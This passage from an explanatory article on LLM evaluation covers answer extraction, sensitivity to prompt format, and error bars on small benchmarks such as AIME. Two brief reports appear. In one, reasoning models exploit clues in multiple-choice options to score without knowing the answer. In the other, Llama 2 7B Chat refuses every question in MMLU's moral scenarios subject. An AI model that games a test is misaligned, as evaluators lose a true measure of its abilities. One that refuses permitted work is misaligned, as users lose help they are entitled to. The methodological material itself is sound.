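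PMI improved accuracy whenever the prompt hid the options. But for the strongest models, hiding the options often gave the worst accuracy, and PMI generally lowered their scores. PMI is also biased against options that are common answers to many questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the options and using PMI for base models, but showing lettered options without PMI for instruction-tuned ones.

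### The first letter and the written answer

Comparing the probabilities of the four letters avoids the problems of answer length and synonyms, since each letter is a single token. But a chatbot may not begin its reply with a letter. If it would reply "Sure, the answer is B", then "A" to "D" are all unlikely first tokens, and the most probable of them may not be B.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's most probable first letter differed from the answer in its written reply. The study gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions without solved examples and asked for a single letter. A separate model then read each reply and identified the chosen option.

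| Model | Letter and text differ | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two methods disagreed on more than half the questions, but accuracy differed by only 6.1 points. As with the flips in compressed models, most disagreements did not change the total, either because both answers were wrong or because gains canceled losses.

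Refusals also make the scores differ. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in one MMLU subject, moral scenarios, because of its safety training. Its text score there was zero, while the first-letter method still recorded a choice for each question. The text score reflects what a user would receive, but a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned may prefer the first-letter score.

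Solved examples can also skew which first letter a model rates most probable. On opinion questions, where the mismatch reached 66%, Wang and colleagues tried a template whose sample answer was "C". Llama 2 70B Chat then rated "C" the most probable first letter about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

Reading answers from the text is difficult too. On the opinion questions, a program that searched replies for the options identified the answer given only 55% of the time, while a model trained on hand-labeled replies did so 99% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) warn that several factors can shift multiple-choice scores, especially when a model writes freely before it chooses. Still, the text is what users see, and Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators examine it directly.

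### Taking the options away

Even an accurate reading of the model's choice may not show whether it could have answered without the options. In one question from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, nine of the ten options are numbers followed by "J/K". The correct one is just "0", so a model could pick it without knowing any physics.

Models that reason before answering are especially good at using such clues. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance when it saw the options without the question. It also found, across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, that scores with options were sometimes much higher than scores on open-ended versions of the same questions. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably solve the problem.

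In answer matching, the model sees the question without the options and writes a free answer. A judge model, given the question and the reference answer, then decides whether the model's answer matches the reference. In one set of instructions for the judge, the model's answer may add detail but must cover everything in the reference, and numbers must agree within 1%. The judge only has to recognize when two answers mean the same thing, without solving the problem itself. This is the Key Problem in a form that current models handle well.

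Answer matching, a proposed replacement for multiple choice, was first tested on difficult mathematics problems, where software can check the final answer. For each problem, the test compared each scoring method's verdict with whether the model's free-form answer was correct. Agreement is measured on a scale from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect).

| Scoring method | Agreement with the correctness of the free answer |
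|---|---|
| Answer matching | 0.97 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Probability of each option's text, with options hidden | 0.07 |

Judging the options separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the agreement between the two methods was 0.43, so they often counted different problems as correct.

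Two of the researchers graded about 1,600 ordinary-language answers that four models gave to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions. Large DeepSeek and Llama judges agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Strong judges without a reference answer did worse, and in more than 80% of their errors they accepted answers the human graders had marked wrong.

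The human graders, like the judge, compared answers with the reference, so a mistake in the reference would mislead both. The comparison between the graders and the judge covered only questions that make sense without their options and have a single correct answer. This filter leaves 126 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions and removes more than half of MMLU-Pro, including much of its law, history and psychology. The researchers did not test whether a model could fool the judge, for example by giving a vague reply or several answers at once.

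On the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions, scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to write their own answers, and the best model scored about 60%. Some models' rankings also changed. Even with the extra judge, the total cost was no higher than for multiple choice, because models write longer replies when they see options. They often solve the problem first, then go back through the options if none matches their answer.

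### Current models and base models

Evaluators now usually score leading models on what they write. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that includes 1,000 open-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. A language model checks each answer against the reference. Multiple-choice tests such as GPQA-Diamond remain in use, but different evaluators' scores for the same model are much closer than they were for LLaMA-65B in 2023. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond results with the scores that developers reported. For seven models, including Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the two differed by less than three points.

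Base models are harder to score this way because they don't reliably answer questions, especially early in training. Developers therefore still use the probabilities of answer letters and option texts to check models during training, so the problems with these methods still matter.

Published scores for base models can be hard to compare for the same reason. On ARC Challenge with 25 solved examples, Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's documentation. The leaderboard compared the probabilities of the option texts, while Meta used the option letters. Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by only 0.8 points on the leaderboard, where the older model scored 59.4%, but by 11 points in Meta's figures.

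To make such scores comparable, Gu and colleagues designed OLMES, a standard for testing base models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It fixes the wording of the prompts and five hand-picked examples for each benchmark, and it specifies how to adjust for length or synonyms. It prescribes PMI for three benchmarks whose answers often have unusual wording. On one of them, OpenBookQA, PMI was the best method for all 15 models in the main study and raised their average from 33.0% to 54.1%. For MMLU, it divides each answer's log-probability by the number of characters in the answer, and for yes-or-no questions it makes no adjustment.

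OLMES also tests each model both by letter, with the options shown, and by option text, with the options hidden. The two methods gave very different results on MMLU:

| Base model | By letter | By option text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8% | 60.7% |

Falcon-7B scores 18 points below Llama 2 7B by letter but only two points below it by option text. Much of the larger gap seems to come from Falcon's trouble with lettered options rather than a lack of knowledge. Models learn to use lettered options during training. OLMo-7B-0424, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored at chance by letter until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, although its score by option text was already informative.

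Under OLMES, a model's official score is the higher of its letter-format and option-text scores. This gives weak models credit for knowledge they can't show in the letter format, and strong models credit for answers that the option-text format misses. But two models' official scores may come from different formats, as with Falcon-7B's 42.1% and Llama 2 13B's 55.8%. When both are scored by option text, the gap between them is 5.5 points instead of 13.7.

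## One character in the prompt: how formatting changes a score

If a standard such as OLMES had worded its prompts differently, the scores might have changed, and perhaps the ranking too. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores depend on the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt.

### Thirty separators

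A few-shot prompt needs a separator between examples, such as a new line, a comma or a semicolon. Su and colleagues tested the new line and 29 punctuation marks and symbols with the same questions and examples. They put the whole prompt in a single message, as a chatbot user might. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, in percent.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Mean over 30 separators |
|---|---|---|---|
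| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.68 (ampersand) | 51.99 (new line) | 39.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05 (dollar sign) | 65.02 (exclamation mark) | 49.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.79 (question mark) | 60.16 (exclamation mark) | 43.36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.18 (closing parenthesis) | 80.23 (exclamation mark) | 73.66 |
| GPT-4o | 32.97 (question mark) | 78.59 (at sign) | 69.30 |

Su and colleagues report spreads of 18.3 to 29.4 points for the three small open models. Their summary lists Qwen's spread as 23.5 points, but that figure omits the dollar sign. Including it gives a spread of 25.0.

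A spread depends only on the best and worst results, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical choice. GPT-4o scored between 61% and 79% with 28 of the 30 separators, and lower only with the colon (48.9%) and the question mark. The spread also varied by benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, it was under six points for every open model except Gemma, while on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it reached 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 29 points for the smaller Llama.

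The separator can also reorder the models. Qwen ranked first of the three small models when the separator was an exclamation mark and last when it was a dollar sign. In the full MMLU results from Su and colleagues, when all three models get the same separator, Qwen leads 25 times, Gemma five times and Llama never. For these models, the results don't quite support the paper's claim that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. Llama can win only if the evaluator gives each model a different separator.

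### How the harness read the answers

For the open models, the harness read answers from log-probabilities. OpenAI's interface did not provide these for GPT-4o, so Su and colleagues automatically searched its written replies for an answer letter. The harness's original search pattern misread the replies, so the researchers replaced it with one that looks for phrases such as "the answer is B" or a letter at the start. A correct reply in another form would still count as wrong. With the question mark, GPT-4o scored only eight points above guessing, and the score alone doesn't show whether its answers were wrong or just worded unexpectedly.

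Log-probabilities have a similar weakness, because the most probable letter may not be the answer the model would write. Part of the spread may therefore come from the scoring, for both open and closed models.

### Telling the model about the separator

Su and colleagues also tried naming the separator in an extra line of the prompt. This raised average MMLU scores from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen, from 39.8% to 42.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 73.7% to 76.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. They left out Gemma, which has no place for such instructions.

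The extra line raised the averages more reliably than it reduced the spread. Qwen's MMLU spread fell from 25.0 points to 15.7, but the two Llama models' spreads hardly changed. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, but its spread also grew, from 29 points to 46.

Not every model is this sensitive to the separator. Su and colleagues trained a Llama model with three billion weights on a public set of requests and responses, and its MMLU scores then ranged only from 57.0% to 58.1% across separators. They don't report the model's scores before this training, so it's unclear whether the training made it stable. Varying the separators in the training data brought no further benefit.

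Having the weights helped Su and colleagues look for a cause. They used a task in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values, and the model has to find the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator between pairs. They then removed parts of the input to see how much each part affected the output. The correct key had 25% more influence when the separator was a new line than when it was a space. Some separators seem to help the model use the relevant part of the prompt, but this doesn't explain why an exclamation mark works better than a question mark.

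### The origin of the 76-point spread

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that generate plausible versions of a prompt by changing its spacing, capital letters, punctuation and option numbering, but not its words. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. In a wider search, with 320 formats for each of 53 tasks, they found a gap of 88 points for LLaMA-2-70B.

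In one task, the model reads a passage and decides which of four kinds of stereotype it concerns. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The lower score is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was not choosing at random.

Most tasks showed smaller effects. With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. Testing more formats can only widen a spread. With 320 formats, the median was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5.

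Formatting can change which model looks better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain them. A format that suits one model may not suit another, so giving every model the same format doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

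The effect of formatting also depended on the scoring method. Sclar and colleagues usually took the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's answer, and 11% of single formatting changes then moved accuracy by at least five points. When they instead required the model's written output to begin with the expected answer, 24% of changes did.

### How much of the problem is rigid scoring?

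Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods that fail to recognize correct answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and option labels. On multiple-choice benchmarks, they first scored the four open models by comparing the log-likelihoods of the options. They then had the models write their answers, which a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with the reference answers.

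With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point around an average of 90% with the judge model. Rankings were also more stable with the judge model. The table shows the average rank correlation between rankings from different templates, where 1 means the order never changed.

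| Benchmark | Models | Standard scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The mathematics results support the argument. Standard scoring for MATH could already accept a correct answer in several forms because it used software that recognizes equivalent expressions. The judge model made almost no difference there.

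On the multiple-choice tests, Hua and colleagues switched from option probabilities to written answers and from a fixed scoring rule to a judge model at the same time. The new procedure is more stable, but the results don't show how much of the gain requires a judge. A careful answer-extraction program might achieve much of it. The choice of judge seems to matter less, since using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same averages and standard deviations on ARC-Challenge.

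Judge models also need prompts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how judges respond to rephrased instructions, including different descriptions of their role. An evaluator who uses a judge to reduce prompt sensitivity therefore also has to check the judge's prompt.

### A stable average can hide unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the models' answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates. Gemma-2's answers got the same mark under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the differences.

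Two templates differ less than the 52% figure suggests, because a single odd result among 12 breaks perfect agreement. Hua and colleagues also report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.67, which implies that two randomly chosen templates led to different marks on at most about one question in six.

That is still a lot for anyone who relies on individual answers. As with the flips in compressed models, gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Better scoring can remove false differences in accuracy, but it does not make the model answer the same question consistently.

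### Does the problem persist in frontier models?

On at least some tests, newer models' scores depend much less on the wording of the prompt. Ku (*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Ku simply asked the question in one prompt, assigned the model the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method in another, and told it to reply with only a letter in a third.

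| Model | Simple prompt | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

The strong models scored so close to 100% that they had little room to vary. The small model in the last row had plenty of room, but its average moved by only 1.3 points.

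When Ku shuffled the order of the options, 308 of the small model's 1,037 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but its accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. Only five of GPT-5's answers changed this way. Random sampling must account for many of the small model's changes, because the model gave the same answer in all five attempts at a question only 35% of the time.

Current models are also more consistent than that small model, but they still fail on some simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, most of them with an image. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The related questions might change the names, the order of the clauses or the image, and their answers can differ.

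Each model answered every question six times without tools. From these results, Kelly and colleagues computed a strict score, which is the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each of the four questions in a group four times.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
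| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the strict score. Some drop is inevitable because the strict score requires all 16 answers to a question to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a strict score of only about 70%. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

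The exam doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because some related questions may be harder than others. In one group, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong, while the other three questions caused few errors. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrong during development, so the results don't give an error rate for everyday use. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On groups without images, the nine best models had strict scores of 83% to 97%.

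The results from Ku and from Kelly and colleagues suggest that rewording a prompt barely changes the average score of a strong model that writes out its answer, but that a model that answers one question correctly may still get a closely related one wrong. Neither study repeated the separator experiment.

### Guessing the task and doing it

Naming the separator raised Qwen's average by 14 points without changing its weights, so the original score can't have measured only what Qwen was able to do. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), the blogger nostalgebraist argued more generally that a base model may write a wrong answer even if it could have written the right one. The documents it learns to continue contain mistakes, so a wrong answer can look like the likely continuation.

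A prompted test measures both whether the model can work out what the evaluator wants and whether it can do it. Suppose a small model works out the task on 50% of questions, gets 80% of those right, and gets no credit on the rest. It scores 40%. A larger model that works out the task on 90% of questions, with the same 80% success rate, scores 72%. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the larger model was much better at the task itself. Prompting can thus underestimate what each model can do and overestimate how much ability improves with size.

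nost supports this with translation experiments by another blogger, janus. Without solved examples, GPT-3 sometimes did not attempt to translate a French sentence at all, and wrote a blank line or more French instead. When it did attempt a translation, the quality appeared to be about the same as with examples. GPT-3 could hardly have learned French from a few sentences in a prompt, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing what the task was.

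As an alternative, nost proposes training the model on the task before testing it. Training gives the model a direct signal about what counts as success, much as food at the end of a maze does for an animal. In the original GPT-3 paper, prompted GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, which was 500 times smaller but had been trained on each task. Either GPT-3 had abilities that the prompts failed to bring out, or its greater size added surprisingly little. The comparison was not quite equal, since BERT usually saw more examples.

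One objection is that training may teach the model an ability it didn't have. nost replies that training only the constants added at each layer, a small part of the network, can bring most of the benefit of full training. This suggests that training mainly strengthens patterns already in the model, but it doesn't rule out new learning, since a small adjustment might also teach a model something simple. In a note added later in 2021, nost withdrew support for some of the draft's claims and pointed to a newer training method that had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size.

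Evaluators still use this approach, called "train-before-test", but its scores can depend on the choice of training data, much as other scores depend on the prompt. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that the same base model can perform very differently after training on different sets of reasoning problems. Some benchmarks also lack suitable training data. MMLU's training set focuses on reading comprehension, for example, while its test covers general knowledge. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set.

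Training is the better test of what a determined user could get out of a model, and it usually requires access to the weights. A prompted score is more useful to a customer who will only send prompts, since a model that misunderstands requests is less useful however much it knows. nost's argument applies most strongly to base models, because instruction tuning teaches a model to work out what people want. That may help explain why Ku's three prompts gave such similar scores.

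### Reporting results from several prompts

An evaluator who can't identify one correct prompt can test several and report how the scores vary. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible formats. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a model's accuracy on the original wording, along with its worst and best accuracy across rewordings that preserve the meaning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five prompts for each task. For reasoning questions, these prompts include one with three solved examples, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one whose only instruction is "The answer is:".

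Suppose an evaluator wants to compare Qwen and Gemma on MMLU but has time to test only the five separators that Su and colleagues mention as typical choices.

| Separator | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 54.8% | 45.3% | 9.5 |
| New line | 52.5% | 54.0% | −1.6 |
| Semicolon | 43.4% | 48.2% | −4.8 |
| Hash | 41.5% | 49.2% | −7.7 |
| Vertical bar | 42.6% | 41.7% | 0.9 |
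| Mean | 47.0% | 47.7% | −0.7 |

An evaluator who tried only one separator would report a clear win for Qwen with the comma or for Gemma with the hash. The average over five separators slightly favors Gemma. But the difference between the models varies so much that, if the five were a random sample of separators, a 95% interval for Qwen's average lead would run from about −9 to 7 points. The evaluator should therefore report that this test doesn't show which model is better.

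With all 30 separators, Qwen leads by 6.4 points on average. The five-separator average put the other model ahead, but its interval included Qwen's 6.4-point lead. Comparing the two models separator by separator is more informative than comparing their ranges, which overlap even with all 30.

The best summary to report depends on how people will use the model. A developer who controls the prompt can test a few formats and keep the best, so that format's score on new questions is the relevant one. Sclar and colleagues accept a single format for this purpose. If users write their own prompts, the average and the low scores matter more. The full range is a poor guide by itself, because it tends to widen as the evaluator adds prompts and can depend on one strange result, such as GPT-4o's score with the question mark.

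Testing 20 prompts on every question takes 20 times as many model runs as testing one. Sclar and colleagues reduce the number of runs with a program that doesn't need access to the weights. It tries each format on small batches of questions, then concentrates on the formats that look best or worst. For a task with 2,500 questions and 320 formats, it can estimate the spread in scores to within two points after running about 5% of the question-format combinations.

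Evaluators still have to use judgment in choosing prompts, because a list of 30 separators or five templates only roughly represents what users type. An evaluator with a record of real requests could give common formats more weight.

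## Thirty mathematics problems: how much of a score is chance

A benchmark score depends partly on chance, even when the weights, prompt and scoring rule are fixed. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that developers have long used to rank reasoning models, shows how much. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so software can check it easily and guessing rarely works. The benchmark for a given year combines that year's two 15-problem papers, as the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* describes, so each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

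### Which problems, and which answers

Chance affects an AIME score in two ways. The software samples tokens at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The setters could also have written 30 different problems of the same kind, and the model might have scored higher or lower on them.

Suppose a model always solves 15 of the problems, never solves 6, and solves each of the other 9 half the time. Its expected score is (15 + 4.5)/30, or 65%. Only the nine uncertain problems vary between runs. Each adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the number solved, for a total of 2.25, so the standard deviation is √2.25 = 1.5 problems, or 5 percentage points. The scores from two runs of this model will differ by at least two problems nearly half the time.

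To include the choice of problems, statisticians treat the 30 as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. If $x$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem, the variance of a single right-or-wrong mark $s$ splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(s)}_{0.2275} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(x)}_{\text{problems: } 0.1525} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}_{\text{answers: } 0.075}$$

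Dividing each part of the variance by 30 and taking the square root gives its standard error, which is how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. Sampling 64 answers to each problem and averaging the marks divides the variance from sampled answers by 64, but doesn't affect the variance from the choice of problems.

| Source of chance | Standard error, one answer per problem | Standard error, 64 answers per problem |
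|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 5.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Choice of problems | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Both | 8.7 points | 7.2 points |

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. It runs from 48% to 82% with one answer per problem, and still runs from 51% to 79% with 64 times as much computation.

Whether to count the choice of problems as a source of chance depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where only those questions matter. Someone reporting a model's score on the 2024 AIME can likewise ignore other problems, but someone claiming that the model is good at competition mathematics has to consider how much the score would vary with different problems.

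The AIME's setters choose problems deliberately, so treating them as a random draw is only an approximation. Still, scores vary a lot between years. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, ten times on each year's problems. It averaged 52.3% on the 2024 problems and 39.0% on the 2025 ones. Variation in the sampled answers alone gives this 13.3-point difference a standard error of only about 2.7 points. The 2025 problems may have been harder for the model, or it may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training.

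### Error bars, and how to shrink them

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators publish a standard error and the number of questions with every score. For marks $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with average $\bar s$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

When every mark is 0 or 1, this is almost exactly $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$, which gives the 8.7 points in the example. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. MGSM, for instance, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in Thai as well, so the 2,500 questions carry less information than 2,500 unrelated ones.

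For such clusters of questions, Miller adds a term for each pair of marks within a cluster, which increases the standard error when those marks are positively correlated. On results from Anthropic models, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, and from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

Repeated answers to one problem form a cluster too. Treating the 64 answers to each of 30 AIME problems as 1,920 independent questions would give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 7.2. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each problem first, then applying the standard-error formula to the 30 averages.

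How many answers to sample per question depends on how much of the score's variance comes from randomness in the answers. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from zero to one. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the score by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths, and sampling more can never cut it by more than two thirds.

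Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to remove this noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. In the AIME example, the model would then always solve or always fail each of the nine uncertain problems. If it solved four or five of them, the standard error would still be about 8.7 points, and sampling more answers could no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions ranges evenly from one third to 1. Its expected score is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at 0.

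### Where logits remove the noise

When an answer is one token long, an evaluator with the logits doesn't have to sample. If a model gives the correct letter of a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.7, the evaluator can record 0.7, the average mark over infinitely many samples, instead of marking a sampled answer 1 or 0. In Miller's example, this cuts the variance by the full two-thirds in a single run. The method assumes that the model would begin its reply with a letter, which some of the Llama 2 chat models often didn't do.

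AIME answers are short, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before giving one. Its chance of being right is an average over every chain of reasoning it might write and, like the average judgment $Q$, has far too many terms to compute. An evaluator could sample some chains and record the probability of the correct answer at the end of each. This is only slightly less noisy than marking each sampled answer right or wrong, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then and the probability is close to 0 or 1. Making the model answer immediately would allow an exact calculation, but it would measure how well the model does without reasoning.

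### Comparing two models on the same problems

Evaluators usually care more about which of two models is better than about either model's score. Suppose a second model resembles the first, except that it solves each of the nine uncertain problems 80% of the time. Its expected score is 74%, 9 percentage points above the first model's. The simplest test treats the two scores as independent, as if they came from different sets of problems, and combines their standard errors as $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$.

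Because both models answered the same problems, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's score from the other's on each problem and computes the standard error of those differences. The 15 easy problems and the 6 impossible ones then contribute differences of zero, so it matters much less how many of each the test happens to include.

| Standard error of the 9-point lead | One answer per problem | 64 answers per problem |
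|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Paired | 6.9 points | 2.6 points |

A lead counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In this example, the lead meets this threshold only when pairing and repeated answers are combined. The example is favorable because the same problems are difficult for both models.

Real models are often similar enough for this to work. Wang, at Meta, measured the noise in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that models with similar overall scores tend to do well on the same questions. After pairing, randomness in sampling the answers usually caused more of the remaining noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points,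 and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing requires the marks on each question, which many reports leave out. For readers with only the published scores, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on these measurements. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$, the same as the standard error of a single score. For models that solve about half of 30 AIME problems, that is 9 points, so a gap would have to be at least about 18 points, or two standard errors, to be convincing.

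An evaluator can also calculate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Under Miller's illustrative assumptions, detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes 969 questions, even if sampling the models' answers adds no noise. For 30 problems, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 17 points, or 34 with a single sampled answer per problem. Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions.

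Small benchmarks remain common because hard problems are expensive to write and check. Wang considers the defense that a single success can be convincing if the problem is hard enough, as when a model solves an important open problem in mathematics. This works only because success was unlikely beforehand. Once models solve some of a benchmark's problems some of the time, comparing their scores requires the same statistics as any other test. These methods are not new, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes their adoption as uneven.

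### Error bars for a perfect score

The usual formula fails when a model solves every problem. If all 30 marks are 1, they don't vary, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This is now a practical problem. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reports that the best ones score nearly perfectly on its AIME benchmark, which uses the 2024 and 2025 problems.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the formula more generally. The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent marks follows a bell curve. This is only reliable when there are enough marks, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for small benchmarks.

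The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. It computes the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the observed score. A model with a true accuracy of 92% can easily solve 30 problems out of 30, so 92% belongs in the interval for a perfect score. These are the 95% intervals for three possible results:

| Problems solved | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
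|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | 50% to 84% | 49% to 81% |
| 29 of 30 | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

The other alternative, a Bayesian one, starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the marks. After $S$ successes on $n$ questions, the estimate of accuracy is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$. For 30 out of 30, its 95% interval runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. Extended versions also handle clusters and paired comparisons, for which Bowyer and colleagues found no other reliable, readily available method on small samples.

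Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual formula's intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. That shortfall is modest and would rarely change a conclusion, although they call the formula's poor coverage "a fairly catastrophic failure". Their objection is stronger for benchmarks of 15 or 30 problems and for scores near 0 or 100%. They agree that the usual formula works with thousands of questions, which is roughly the size Miller wants benchmarks to be, but argue that evaluators should still prefer the alternatives because these work at least as well on large benchmarks and take only a few lines of code.

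### Which claimed gains survived

In early 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had made small reasoning models much better at mathematics. Many of these models were built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them on the same software and hardware, with sampling settings tuned for each model.

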